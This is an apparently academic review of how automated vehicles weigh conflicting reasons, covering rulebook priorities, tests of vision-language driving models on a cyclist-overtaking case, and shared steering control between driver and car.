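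The best manoeuvre depends on the risk measure and the thresholds. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of hitting somebody, the car keeps going. Otherwise, it moves over if going a metre outside the lane is acceptable, and brakes if it isn't. Slowing gently can also be best, for instance under the worst-case measure if the collision threshold is between 175 and 225 and the car may not leave its lane. But the designer would then have to classify a violation of 175, which means hitting a pedestrian at about 48 km/h, as acceptable.

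Wongpiromsarn proves that these comparisons still can't form a cycle, whatever mix of risk measures the rules use. The collision rule can use the worst case, for example, while the comfort rule uses the average. Wongpiromsarn also shows that if another manoeuvre has a lower risk-aware violation than the optimal one on some rule, the optimal one must have a real chance of doing better on a different rule that isn't lower in priority. An engineer can therefore always identify what the car might gain in exchange. This second result requires only that a risk measure never rates larger violations as less risky.

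The proofs guarantee consistency under whatever ranking and thresholds the designer chooses, so they can't show that the choices are good. They also don't guarantee that the designer has included every danger. An incident in Romania motivated the pedestrian example. A Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and the Tesla hit an oncoming car. None of the example's scenarios includes an oncoming car, so moving over seems safer than it was in Romania.

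### Searching for a manoeuvre in fifty milliseconds

The March method ranks a short list of manoeuvres. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), published in September, searches a continuous range of them when the only way to find a manoeuvre's risk is to simulate it. The algorithm first puts any unranked rules in some order. It then divides the range of manoeuvres into boxes and tests points in them. It uses the results, and a limit on how quickly risk can change between similar manoeuvres, to calculate the lowest and highest risk possible in each box. It discards boxes that can't contain the best result on the top rule, splits the widest of the rest, and later applies the next rule to the boxes that remain.

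Wongpiromsarn proves that the algorithm, whenever it is stopped, returns a manoeuvre with a valid limit, for each rule, on how far it might be from the best available. Under further assumptions, these limits shrink to zero as computing time increases. If the search stops early, it may keep manoeuvres that are only close to the best on a higher-ranked rule and use lower-ranked rules to choose among them, which slightly weakens the strict priority.

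In one of two experiments, Wongpiromsarn ran the algorithm on an artificial problem with a known answer. It discarded unpromising regions much faster than standard versions of the same kind of search. The problem had only one rule, so the experiment didn't test how the algorithm handles priorities among rules.

The other simulated a car merging onto a motorway lane at 15 metres per second, between a car ahead and a car behind. Avoiding collisions ranked first, followed by not forcing the rear car to brake hard, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The first three rules used conditional value at risk. The simulated drivers ranged from prompt to unresponsive. The starting manoeuvre already met the collision threshold, so the algorithm went straight to the braking rule. The rear car's braking was 0.28 m/s² above that rule's threshold, and the algorithm took less than a millisecond to find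 a manoeuvre that met it. The algorithm reached its final choice within 22 milliseconds, under the 50-millisecond limit, and made the same choice in every run.

These times exclude the simulations that measured the risk, about 370 evaluations per run. Wongpiromsarn expects a neural network to replace them in practice, which would add its own errors. The guarantee also assumes a known limit on how quickly risk changes, but the merging experiment used an estimate from random samples plus a margin. If the true limit is higher than this, the algorithm could discard a box that contains the best manoeuvre.

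In this experiment, the collision rule measures how far the outlines of two cars overlap, and its threshold allows an average overlap of 1.5 centimetres across the worst simulated cases. The highest-ranked rule therefore permits a small chance of contact, which the vehicle can accept in order to better satisfy lower-ranked rules.

### A centimetre against an hour

The main objection to strict priority is that a trivial gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. In the cyclist case, passing with the large gap ranks first if the rules are ordered clearance, delay, line. If the cyclist drifts slightly and the gap becomes one centimetre too small, staying behind ranks first, even if that means an hour's delay. Exact ties are also rare when rules are scored in metres and seconds, so in practice the top rule would decide nearly every case.

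An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how serious this can be. They had two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in each lane, so that the car couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted alike, the planned path swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and made the impact slower. When collisions that were the car's fault counted as worse than any others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. That order ranks even a slow bump that is the car's fault as worse than a fatal crash that is someone else's.

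Thresholds are the most direct reply. Wongpiromsarn includes them to stop the car from over-optimising the higher-ranked rules, and a tolerance of 20 centimetres would make the cyclist's missing centimetre irrelevant. But the problem remains beyond the threshold, where the car must still choose a shortfall of 20 centimetres over one of 21, whatever the delay.

It might seem more natural to ignore any *difference* of less than 20 centimetres, but that can make the preferences circular. Suppose clearance comes first and delay second:

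| Option | Clearance shortfall | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 cm | 60 s |
| B | 15 cm | 30 s |
| C | 30 cm | 0 s |

B beats A, because their shortfalls are close enough to tie and B is quicker. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their shortfalls differ by 30 centimetres, which is too much to ignore. A fixed threshold avoids this cycle by treating every shortfall up to a set limit as equally good.

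The designer can also put rules in the same group and merge them. If clearance and delay shared a rank, and a metre of clearance counted as much as ten minutes of delay, a centimetre would count as much as six seconds. That removes the objection within the group but brings back weights, so a long enough delay could justify frightening the cyclist. Most of a full rulebook might work this way. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software and estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. With about 17 rules per group on average, many everyday conflicts would be between rules in the same group, which the ranking can't resolve.

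Strict priority is easier to defend for grave harms. In a weighted sum, enough small conveniences can outweigh a serious injury, which many people would want to rule out. Giving strict priority to avoiding collisions above an agreed level of risk prevents this, while groups and weights can handle comfort, smoothness and small delays. The clearance rule is harder to rank because breaches range from a minor centimetre to a dangerous metre too close to a cyclist. It would probably be better as two rules, with a minimum safe gap near the top and extra room for comfort lower down.

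### What an unranked pair means

When line and delay are unranked, the rulebook can't choose between the large gap and staying behind. Censi and colleagues regard this as useful. They quote the maxim "good specifications specify little" and leave manufacturers free to settle details that whoever writes the rulebook doesn't care about. That makes sense for comfort and path length, but people do care whether cars cross double lines. Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should settle priorities about safety and liability after a public debate.

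There may also be a ranking that nobody has found yet. Xiao and colleagues suggest completing a partial ranking with empirical studies or local data. A survey could show how much delay people would accept before wanting a car to cross the line. But it couldn't settle a real disagreement, like the experts' split over the policymaker and the passenger, because asking more people would mainly measure that split more exactly.

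Respect for a shared rule and a person's time may also have no exact ranking. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good, a relation she calls parity. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. If the large gap and a 60-second wait were equally good, a 55-second wait would have to be better than the large gap. Someone who still can't choose after the wait gets five seconds shorter evidently didn't think the original options were equal. They might just be unsure which is better, though, so the test doesn't prove parity.

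An unranked pair in a rulebook passes this test, since shortening the wait to 55 seconds still doesn't make either option better. But a wait of one second or three hours would also be unranked against crossing the line by 1.5 metres, and hardly anybody finds those cases difficult. Even if the two values are on a par in the middle range, leaving their rules unranked treats every conflict between them as open. The rulebook would describe parity better if it set limits at both ends, giving the line priority for short delays and the delay priority for extreme ones.

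The car still has to act, so Wongpiromsarn's September algorithm ranks the unranked rules before it starts. Any ranking that respects the existing priorities is equally consistent with the original rulebook, so one manufacturer's cars could cross the line while another's stayed behind. If the rules are unranked because information is missing, a survey or trial could show that one manufacturer is wrong. No further evidence would do so if the rules are on a par, which fits Kozlovski's point that reasons can leave a decision open. Chang thinks people facing such a choice can commit themselves to one of the options. A legislature can make that commitment for everyone on the road, but a manufacturer has a much weaker claim to make it for a cyclist who never bought the car.

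## Testing whether a vision-language model responds to stated reasons

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, such as a recommendation to overtake. Unlike a rulebook, it has no ranked list that anyone can read to check whether the rule against crossing a double line outranks the passenger's wish to avoid delay. It computes its answer from a vast set of numbers adjusted in training, and none of them is the weight given to the cyclist's safety. An engineer can ask the model for its reasons, but the model generates that reply by the same process, and the reasons it states may have played no part in the choice.

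Researchers therefore have to infer the ranking from the model's choices. They hold the scene fixed, change one thing and see whether the recommendation changes. But several rankings can fit the same choices. A model that always recommends staying behind the cyclist may rank the law first, or it may avoid all manoeuvres.

### The cyclist case as a prompt

Suryana and colleagues used this method in *CARE-Drive*, published in February 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions, but left out newer models such as GPT-5.2 because of cost and access.

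Each prompt included a still image of the road from the driver's position, made in the driving simulator CARLA, and a description of speeds, distances and other traffic. The car had been following 10 metres behind the cyclist for 24 seconds. Earlier research suggested that cyclists become uncomfortable after about 10 seconds of this and drivers become impatient after about 15. The model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind, and could not choose the gap.

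In the baseline prompt, the researchers told the model that it was the decision-making component of an automated vehicle and gave it no reasons. In the other prompts, they added a policy with all thirteen categories of reason from the expert interviews. They instructed the model to put avoiding physical harm first and to weigh the rest by stated principles. In some prompts, they also asked it to reason step by step (chain of thought) or to work through the benefits and risks of each option separately (tree of thought).

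The same prompt can produce different answers, so the researchers ran each prompt 30 times. The table shows how often each model chose to overtake when there was no other traffic.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, chain of thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, tree of thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Suryana and colleagues interpret the zeros as strict rule compliance. That is plausible, but simple caution could also produce them. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), small language models driving in a simulator often slowed down or did nothing, although the prompt told them to maintain a high speed whenever it was safe. Suryana and colleagues didn't repeat the baseline on a road with a broken line, where the law couldn't have explained the models staying behind.

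The benchmark answer was overtaking, which six of the seven experts with a recorded recommendation had favoured. A model that overtook in every situation would match it, so the test needs scenes where overtaking is less attractive.

### An oncoming car and a car behind

The researchers next gave GPT-4.1 two further scenes, one with an oncoming car and one with a car following. They also varied whether the model could explain itself at any length or only in a few sentences. With the tree-of-thought prompt, it chose to overtake at these rates:

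| Scene | No length limit | A few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No other traffic | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming car | 93% | 0% |
| Car behind | 40% | 3% |

Without a length limit, the model was more likely to overtake with a car coming towards it than on an empty road, although an oncoming car is no reason to prefer overtaking. Suryana and colleagues describe the 93% as strongly aligned with expert judgement, and they chose tree of thought for the rest of the study partly because of it. But the experts judged a scene with an empty opposite lane. The pass may still have been safe, since the oncoming car was 8.5 seconds from a collision and human drivers who overtake cyclists in oncoming traffic leave about 3.3 seconds on average.

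The short format gives more sensible results in the first two scenes, since the model passes when the lane is empty and waits when it isn't. But the model also stays behind almost every time a car is following, although several experts counted held-up traffic as a reason to pass.

### Which facts changed the choice

In the last stage, the researchers kept the image of the oncoming car and changed facts in the text. They used five values for the time to collision, from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, and three for the following time, from 12 to 24 seconds. They also varied whether a car was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry and whether the explanation had to be short. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times, which gave 3,600 answers.

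They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each change multiplies the odds of overtaking (the chance of overtaking divided by the chance of staying behind). The baseline case is 1.7 seconds to collision, 12 seconds of following, no car behind, no hurry and no length limit. Each row changes one of these conditions.

| Change | Odds multiplied by | Predicted chance of overtaking |
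|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to collision | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Car behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | 0.95 (not significant) | 11.9% |
| Only a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

By these figures, a car behind raised the odds about as much as three extra seconds before a collision. The policy demanded strict priority for avoiding harm, so pressure from behind shouldn't compensate for a smaller safety margin. The choices look more like the result of a weighted sum, unless the model treated the following car as a danger in itself.

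Even that trade-off doesn't hold in the other scenes. With no oncoming traffic, the presence of a car behind reduced overtaking from 77% to 40%. Dancy's holism allows the same reason to count for an action in one context and against it in another, but it is hard to see why a following car should favour overtaking only when another car is approaching.

Mentioning the passenger's hurry made the model less likely to overtake. Suryana and colleagues expected more overtaking, because human drivers take more risks under time pressure, but that is evidence about motivating reasons. By the principle they drew from the experts, the passenger's convenience can't justify crossing the line, so the hurry should have made no difference. Perhaps mentioning it acts as a warning against rushing, but the experiment can't confirm this.

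Following time should have mattered more, since some experts favoured overtaking to relieve the cyclist of a car close behind. It had no effect in the regression, but the regression estimates a single effect across all conditions and may hide a more complicated one. The raw results suggest that the effect varied with the gap and the length of the explanation.

### What the design supports

Stating the reasons changed the choice. When the researchers added only the policy, GPT-4.1 went from 0 to 20 overtakes out of 30, and mini from 0 to 15. This result is for the policy as a whole, because the prompts never included some of the thirteen reasons without the rest. The last stage doesn't separate them either, because it changed facts about the traffic and kept the policy in every prompt. It therefore can't show whether the model would have responded to a larger gap without the policy.

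The evidence that the choice moved in the *justified* direction is mixed. The policy moved the models towards the experts' preference, and a longer time to collision made overtaking more likely, as it should. The hurry and the following time didn't affect the choice as the experts' reasons would suggest. The researchers also selected GPT-4.1 and its prompt because they matched the experts, so some of the agreement comes from that selection. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), which edits hazards into road scenes, shows why the quality of a response needs to be checked separately. Of the seven planners tested, Impromptu VLA changed its trajectory most, but others handled the hazards more safely.

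Tests also differ in which direction they count as justified. The benchmark in *SafeDriveVLA* (2026), which has 300 scenes with conflicting driving commands, classifies any crossing into the oncoming lane as unsafe. Overtaking across the double line with a large gap would fail under that definition but succeed under the one in *CARE-Drive*.

The design can't show that the choice came from the reasons rather than the wording of the prompt. *CARE-Drive* presents its method in the abstract as a test of whether reasons "causally influence" decisions, but disclaims causality in the discussion. The disclaimer goes slightly too far, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same and so adding the policy did cause the change. But it is unknown which property of the added text was responsible. A long list of considerations besides the law might have led the model to treat breaking the law as acceptable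 here, whatever the reasons listed.

Three further prompts would help to settle whether the content of the reasons matters. If it does, rewording the policy should change little, and the model should stay behind the cyclist when given either an irrelevant text of equal length or a policy that puts the traffic rule first.

Asking for a short explanation changed the odds more than the entire range of times to collision did, although the request contains no information about the road. This gives grounds to doubt that the model is responding to the stated reasons. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), a study of how language models trade money against inconvenience, changing a single space once switched Gemini 2.0 Flash from accepting an offer to rejecting it. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) found that, in a merging task, the same parts of a prompt biased different models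 in different ways, so a policy that works on GPT-4.1 may not work on another model.

Suryana and colleagues checked 360 of the explanations and found that all of them mentioned the ban on crossing the line. This rules out the possibility that the model failed to identify the ban, but it doesn't show whether the ban influenced the model's choices, because a model can mention a rule without the rule affecting its decision.

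### Rewriting the model's own reasoning

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) controls for rewording, which *CARE-Drive* does not. The study tested four vision-language-action models, which produce a trajectory as well as text. The researchers changed the decision in the reasoning each model had generated, for example from nudging right to nudging left, and had the model plan again from the altered text. They subtracted the change in trajectory that a harmless paraphrase caused, and compared the effect with the change in trajectory when they blanked out the cameras.

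For Alpamayo 1.5, a model from Nvidia, altering the decision moved the trajectory by 14% to 19% of that yardstick. For two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, the average effect of altering it was about 3%, while deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler had an effect of about 16%. Those two models depended more on having some text than on its content.

An explanation can match an action without having produced it. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its stated direction, left or right, in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset, yet most rewrites of its reasoning barely changed the trajectory. The same features of the scene may have produced both the statement and the trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to rewrites, but its stated direction was correct in only 71 of 155 cases, which is close to chance.

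*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a more negative result for Alpamayo 1.5, with no measurable influence from inserted reasoning even when the text called for emergency braking in one run and hard acceleration in another. The two studies used different tests, so their results may not conflict, but neither suggests that the stated reasons are the main influence on how the model drives. Both altered reasoning at an intermediate stage, whereas Suryana and colleagues put reasons in the instructions, where they could have more influence.

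### When rules or instructions conflict

The cyclist case has no agreed answer, so errors are hard to count. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing conflicts that traffic law can settle. It uses about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on the driving rules of five countries, with simulated images and four possible answers. The hardest level pairs an obligation with a prohibition. For instance, a duty to make way for an ambulance might require a driver to cross a line that another rule forbids crossing.

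GPT-5 pro did best of the 14 models, answering 87% of single-rule questions correctly but only 44% of those with a conflict. The smallest models scored about 25% on conflicts, no better than guessing. Thirty human drivers, who answered a sample of 100 questions from each level, scored above 98%. Poor vision explains little of the gap, because GPT-5 pro reached only 47% when a written description replaced the images. Training on the benchmark's own questions raised the best of five smaller models to 60%.

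These results cast doubt on any plan to give a model the traffic code and have it infer the priorities. They don't show how the model would weigh a traffic rule against a cyclist's nervousness, because no statute ranks the two.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether driving models do what a passenger asks. It gave each model two opposite but feasible instructions in the same simulated scene, such as to pass a vehicle or to follow it. The test covered six models and 64 such pairs, each in three wordings. In 93.2% of successful runs, the model failed the matching run with the opposite instruction.

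That figure is less damning than it sounds, because a model that succeeded at random 8% of the time would have no matching success for 92% of its successes. The evidence against LMDrive is clearer. It carried out 14 instructions under all three wordings but never carried out the opposite of any of them, which suggests that it would have done the same things without being told. Alpamayo 1.5 had a more encouraging result in one scene, where it passed when asked to pass and followed when asked to follow.

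You et al. also tried six requests that conflicted with safety or feasibility. LMDrive stayed safe in five of them but gave a proper refusal in only two. Across the six models, all 24 trials that called for a fallback or a limited alternative failed. If a passenger says "overtake now" as a lorry approaches, the useful response is to wait until the lorry has gone and then overtake, which requires more than avoiding the lorry.

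### From the prompt to the road

In the main *CARE-Drive* experiment, the time to collision was a number in the text and the image never changed, so the model didn't have to judge the oncoming car's speed through a camera. That judgement is much of what makes overtaking difficult. The simulated scene also had no bend that could hide a car and no cyclist who might look back or wobble.

Speed is another obstacle. With an oncoming car and no length limit, the model took almost 20 seconds on average to answer the tree-of-thought prompt. By then, an 8.5-second gap would have long closed and the cyclist would have ridden about 70 metres. Answers in the short format took under 6 seconds, so the researchers used that format when they connected the model to a moving car in CARLA. The car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind the cyclist when another car was coming. This showed that a simulated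 car can carry out the model's decisions, but with oncoming traffic the car did the opposite of what the model had chosen 93% of the time in the tests that helped select the prompt.

Even a correct answer would leave much of the manoeuvre undecided. "Overtake" doesn't specify whether the car passes 0.8 or 1.5 metres from the cyclist. In a real vehicle, another part of the software would have to choose the gap, and it might not receive the reasons given in the prompt.

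## When driver and vehicle disagree during an overtake

A level 2 vehicle always has a driver, who can turn the wheel regardless of the software's planned path. Several of the interviewed experts expected an impatient driver to do this behind the cyclist. The driver's reasons then compete with those that designers built into the vehicle, such as keeping to the lane. Neither the driver nor the vehicle ranks these reasons at that moment, so the outcome depends on how the steering system divides control between them.

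### Two ways to divide the steering

Under traded control, the driver and the automation take turns steering. Under haptic shared control, both apply force to the steering wheel at the same time, so the driver feels the automation's force. If the driver steers left while the automation steers right, the driver has to push harder.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built a simple version of each for a driving simulator. In their version of traded control, the automation releases control of the steering wheel when the driver's torque, or turning force, exceeds 0.2 newton metres. On a wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres, that is about the force of a 100-gram weight hanging from the rim. Once the driver's torque stays below this level for more than a second, the automation gradually takes back control.

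A threshold this low makes it easy for the driver to take over, but control can also switch when the driver doesn't intend it to. A hand resting heavily on one side of the wheel could turn the automation off. A driver who pulls out to pass the cyclist and then relaxes could lose the steering halfway through, since the pass takes about four seconds and the automation waits only one second before taking back control.

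### A ranking made of force

A simple model shows how this division of control settles a conflict. The driver and the automation each want the car to be a certain distance over the centre line, and each pushes harder the further the car is from that position. The car settles where the two forces balance:

position = (1 − A) × driver's target + A × automation's target

The automation's authority, A, is 0 when the driver has full control and 1 when the automation does. If, for every metre of error, the automation pushes with force *a* and the driver with force *d*, then A = a / (a + d). Real steering is more complicated, because the forces turn a wheel and the car takes time to respond.

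Suppose the software has planned a small-gap pass, with the car 20 centimetres over the line, and the driver wants a large gap, which needs 90 centimetres. With the cyclist in the usual position, the formula gives these results:

| Automation's authority (A) | Distance over the line | Gap to the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 m | 1.50 m |
| 0.2 | 0.76 m | 1.36 m |
| 0.5 | 0.55 m | 1.15 m |
| 0.8 | 0.34 m | 0.94 m |
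| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.80 m |

When the driver and vehicle have equal authority, the cyclist gets the medium gap because the driver's and vehicle's forces balance there, not because anyone has judged it best. In the Delft scoring simulation, the medium gap was never the only preferred option.

The formula also doesn't account for why the driver or the software favours a particular gap. If the software steers for the large gap and a careless driver in a hurry steers for the small one, an authority of 0.2 leaves the cyclist only 94 centimetres, even though the same setting let a careful driver protect the cyclist. An engineer who sets A is deciding whose operational reason prevails, though they may think of it as adjusting how the steering feels. Under haptic shared control, the driver can also change A by gripping harder, so a stronger driver's reasons count for more.

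Under traded control, A is normally 0 or 1, so either the driver or the automation has full control. This can be safer than blending their inputs. If a lorry appears and the driver wants to drop back behind the cyclist while the automation continues the pass, equal authority could leave the car straddling the line, even though either plan might have worked on its own.

### The motorcyclist the automation missed

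George and colleagues recruited 24 licensed drivers aged 23 to 36 from among students and researchers at Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and steered a simulated car along 1.4 kilometres of two-way rural road. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and all other traffic at 40 km/h, so the driver had to move into the opposite lane repeatedly to pass nine slower vehicles. Five other vehicles came the other way.

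The participants had no pedals. Staying behind, which is the safest response to many doubts about an overtake, was therefore impossible.

After some practice, each participant drove once with full manual steering and then eight times with automation. The automated drives were in random order, four under each form of control. The automation followed a recorded path that didn't adapt to the driver and always led into a motorcyclist, as if the car hadn't detected the motorcycle. It gave no warning. The researchers had told participants that the system might cause collisions and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

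The table gives the differences in behaviour between the two forms of control, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Traded control compared with haptic shared control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 longer |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 fewer |
| Highest torque the driver applied | 0.57 higher |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 shorter |
| Opposing torque, steering reversals, jerk, deviation from the recorded path | No clear difference |

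George and colleagues conclude that haptic shared control keeps drivers more engaged. The top two rows support this less than they seem to, because the researchers measured them differently for each form of control. Under shared control, they counted a reaction as soon as the two torques opposed each other. Under traded control, they counted it only once the automation's authority had fallen below a set level, which probably adds some delay. They also counted every new moment of opposition as a takeover under shared control, but under traded control the automation stayed off for at least a second after each takeover and couldn't be overruled again until it came back on.

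Time to collision doesn't have this problem and is the measure that matters most to the motorcyclist, but the evidence for a difference in it is weak (p = 0.03). Suryana, who reports the same experiment in his dissertation, applied a stricter test to allow for the number of comparisons. The difference in the driver's highest torque passed that test, but the difference in time to collision didn't.

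### What matched the drivers' sense of control

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. These covered having enough control, being understood by the vehicle, understanding it, working with it, responsibility, safety and trust. Suryana's dissertation gives the estimated differences, which take the drivers' behaviour into account.

| Rating | Traded control compared with haptic shared control |
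|---|---|
| I felt safe | 1.17 lower |
| I had sufficient control | 1.03 lower |
| I understood the vehicle | 0.85 lower |
| We were working together | 0.79 lower |
| I trusted the vehicle | 0.68 lower |
| The vehicle understood me | No clear difference |
| I felt responsible | No clear difference |

Drivers therefore seemed to prefer sharing the wheel, even with a system that steered them towards a motorcyclist. George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory, because they had made no predictions about them and didn't correct for the number of tests. Both systems were also deliberately basic, and a traded-control system that sounded an alarm before handing over control might have scored better.

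The researchers then tested whether behaviour could reveal what drivers felt, which would be useful because a car can measure torque during an overtake but can't survey the driver. The data supported one of their fifteen predictions, that the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood by the vehicle. The researchers measured this conflict by multiplying the two torques. If the driver pushes left with 2 newton metres and the automation pushes right with 1.5, the conflict is 3.

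None of the five measures matched the feeling of sufficient control as expected. Drivers who reacted later felt more in control, the opposite of what was expected. Complacency may explain this, since someone who feels in control may relax and respond late. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control had higher ratings and faster reactions. But their analysis already accounts for the form of control, so complacency could still explain the pattern within each form. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. The result may also be due to chance, as it doesn't pass the dissertation's stricter test.

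The exploratory results suggest that drivers can feel in control without feeling understood. Under shared control, drivers who had more conflict with the automation tended to report more control. Perhaps overriding the automation makes drivers feel powerful but not understood.

These ratings can't establish that the vehicle met the tracking condition, because the automation followed the same kind of recorded path whatever the driver wanted. A driver who happened to want that path would have felt little resistance and might have given the vehicle a high score. George and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning alone could make drivers feel understood. A manufacturer could therefore improve its ratings by softening the steering, without making its cars respond any better to human reasons.

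Participants' written comments help explain the ratings. They liked light guidance and being able to override the automation easily, but disliked forces that opposed their intentions and having to readjust after an abrupt takeover. One described the car returning to its lane too early, which could have caused a crash. Some felt less responsible under traded control when their hands were off the wheel. One felt less responsible under shared control when the automation seemed to force a move, which is a reasonable complaint because it is hard to accept responsibility for a manoeuvre while resisting it.

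### Drivers who felt safe when the car got it wrong

Owners who use such a system every day can describe situations that a simulator leaves out. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed 99 of 103 existing interviews with Tesla drivers who had access to Full Self-Driving Beta. A program searched the transcripts for passages where words about safety or trust appeared close to mentions of accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping to a lane. The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which they called tracking the driver's reasons, and how the driver felt about it.

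Adding up their counts for the four driving tasks gives these totals:

| What the driver expressed | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never described feeling unsafe when the car did what they wanted. This is partly due to the method, because the researchers used the same remarks to judge whether drivers felt safe and whether the car did what they wanted. Someone explaining why they felt unsafe will nearly always mention something the car did wrong.

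The thirteen cases in the top row are more informative because these drivers felt safe even though the car had failed to track their reasons. One kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another said the car sometimes slowed too late for a stop sign, but that braking manually solved the problem. They felt safe because they could overrule the car. Good experiences also helped. One driver felt more comfortable the more they drove, though they still intervened whenever uncertain.

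Some of the other exceptions depend on what counts as a reason. One car kept its indicator on throughout a lane change, whereas human drivers sometimes let it blink only twice. Suryana and colleagues counted this as a failure to track because the car behaved differently from a person, even though its driver liked the behaviour. Another driver doubted the car's choice of lane until that lane turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The car went against the driver's expectation but served the driver's reason for changing lanes, which was to get ahead.

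In the one case that went in the opposite direction, a driver thought the car could probably brake faster than a human in an emergency but still didn't trust it, because they had to assess every situation themselves. That distrust seems sensible with a level 2 system, and a manufacturer that tried to correct it might make its drivers less careful.

### One reason followed, another failed

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) used the same interviews, so their study isn't an independent check on the earlier one. They examined four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and steering that keeps the car in its lane. For each description, they asked whether the feature had worked as Tesla says it should and whether the driver felt safe or trusted it.

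Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring passed both tests in more than 80% of the descriptions. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Drivers said these features had prevented crashes, but had also braked for obstacles that weren't there and failed to react to debris on a motorway.

In other cases a feature worked as intended but the driver still objected. Suryana and colleagues describe these as meeting the carmaker's expectations but not the driver's. But the driver usually shared the carmaker's aim, so the car had followed one of the driver's reasons but not another. The last example in the table comes from the 2024 analysis.

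| What the car did | Reason it followed | Reason it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its lane beside parked cars | Staying in the lane | Keeping a comfortable distance from the parked cars |
| Warned and braked for a car turning across the road about 200 metres ahead | Avoiding a collision in front | Not being hit from behind |
| Braked and hesitated in traffic | Avoiding a collision | Driving predictably for the people behind |
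| Limited its acceleration while changing lanes | Changing lanes gently | Matching the speed of other traffic |

The parked-car example closely resembles the cyclist case. A car in the middle of its lane has 85 centimetres on each side, but the cyclist and the space beside the kerb take up 1.1 metres, so a car that stayed centred would hit the bicycle. A driver who moves left to make room may feel the lane-keeping system push the car back towards the cyclist, unless its designers have made it yield to the driver. The system would be following the driver's wish to stay in the lane when the driver has a better reason to leave it.

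#### Ready to take over

An override helps only if the driver is ready to use it. In the 2025 study, 39 drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 mentioned keeping only one. Several kept just enough weight on the wheel to register on the car's torque sensor. Here, torque is therefore as poor a sign of whether drivers are paying attention as it is of what they intend in traded control.

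Drivers tended to be more alert when using Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta in towns than when using Autopilot, its simpler system, on motorways. They paid closer attention to the system they trusted less. One driver said they were less prepared to intervene with Autopilot because they were enjoying the scenery.

In the propositions that accompany his dissertation, Suryana concludes that the only way to keep people feeling responsible during automated driving is to make them constantly perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, every improvement in the software makes its human supervisor less reliable. But the evidence comes from volunteers describing their own habits, most of them recruited through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts. It shows that alertness falls as trust rises, but it doesn't show that a sense of hazard is the only way to keep drivers alert.

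### Nobody asked the cyclist

The researchers acknowledge that they asked only drivers in all three studies. The studies can therefore show when a driver feels safe, understood or in control, but not whether people outside the car would agree.

In the simulator, participants who spent longer in the opposite lane tended to feel safer, perhaps because they were giving the vehicles they passed more room. A cyclist would welcome the extra room, but an oncoming driver might feel differently about the car staying in their lane for longer. The motorcyclist was simulated, so the only evidence of what the failure would have been like for a real rider is the time to collision, which measures how close the car came to a crash but not how frightening that would have been.

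The Tesla driver with a foot near the accelerator is another example. The driver feels safe because they can override the car when it brakes for no reason. But if the car brakes because a cyclist wobbled, and the driver mistakes this for another false alarm, pressing the accelerator puts the cyclist in danger. The cyclist can't see the driver's foot or choose whether to rely on the driver's judgement.

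In the questionnaire for Suryana's expert interviews, experts imagined being the cyclist and rated, at seven moments during an overtake, how far the vehicle considered their wish to ride with a sense of safety. The published analysis leaves out these ratings, though, and the experts were watching a video, so they weren't in any danger. Researchers could instead connect a bicycle simulator to a driving simulator and question the cyclist and the driver after each pass. If the driver took over and both said the pass was better, that would be much stronger evidence for the driver's judgement than the driver's rating alone.

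### When the driver should prevail

Two drivers might take the wheel behind the cyclist for different reasons. One has seen the cyclist glance over their shoulder, guesses that they are about to turn, and cancels the pass the car has begun. The other is late for work and pulls out just before a bend. Both may apply the same torque, but only the first has a justifying reason. A torque sensor measures how hard a driver turns the wheel, which at best indicates how motivated they are.

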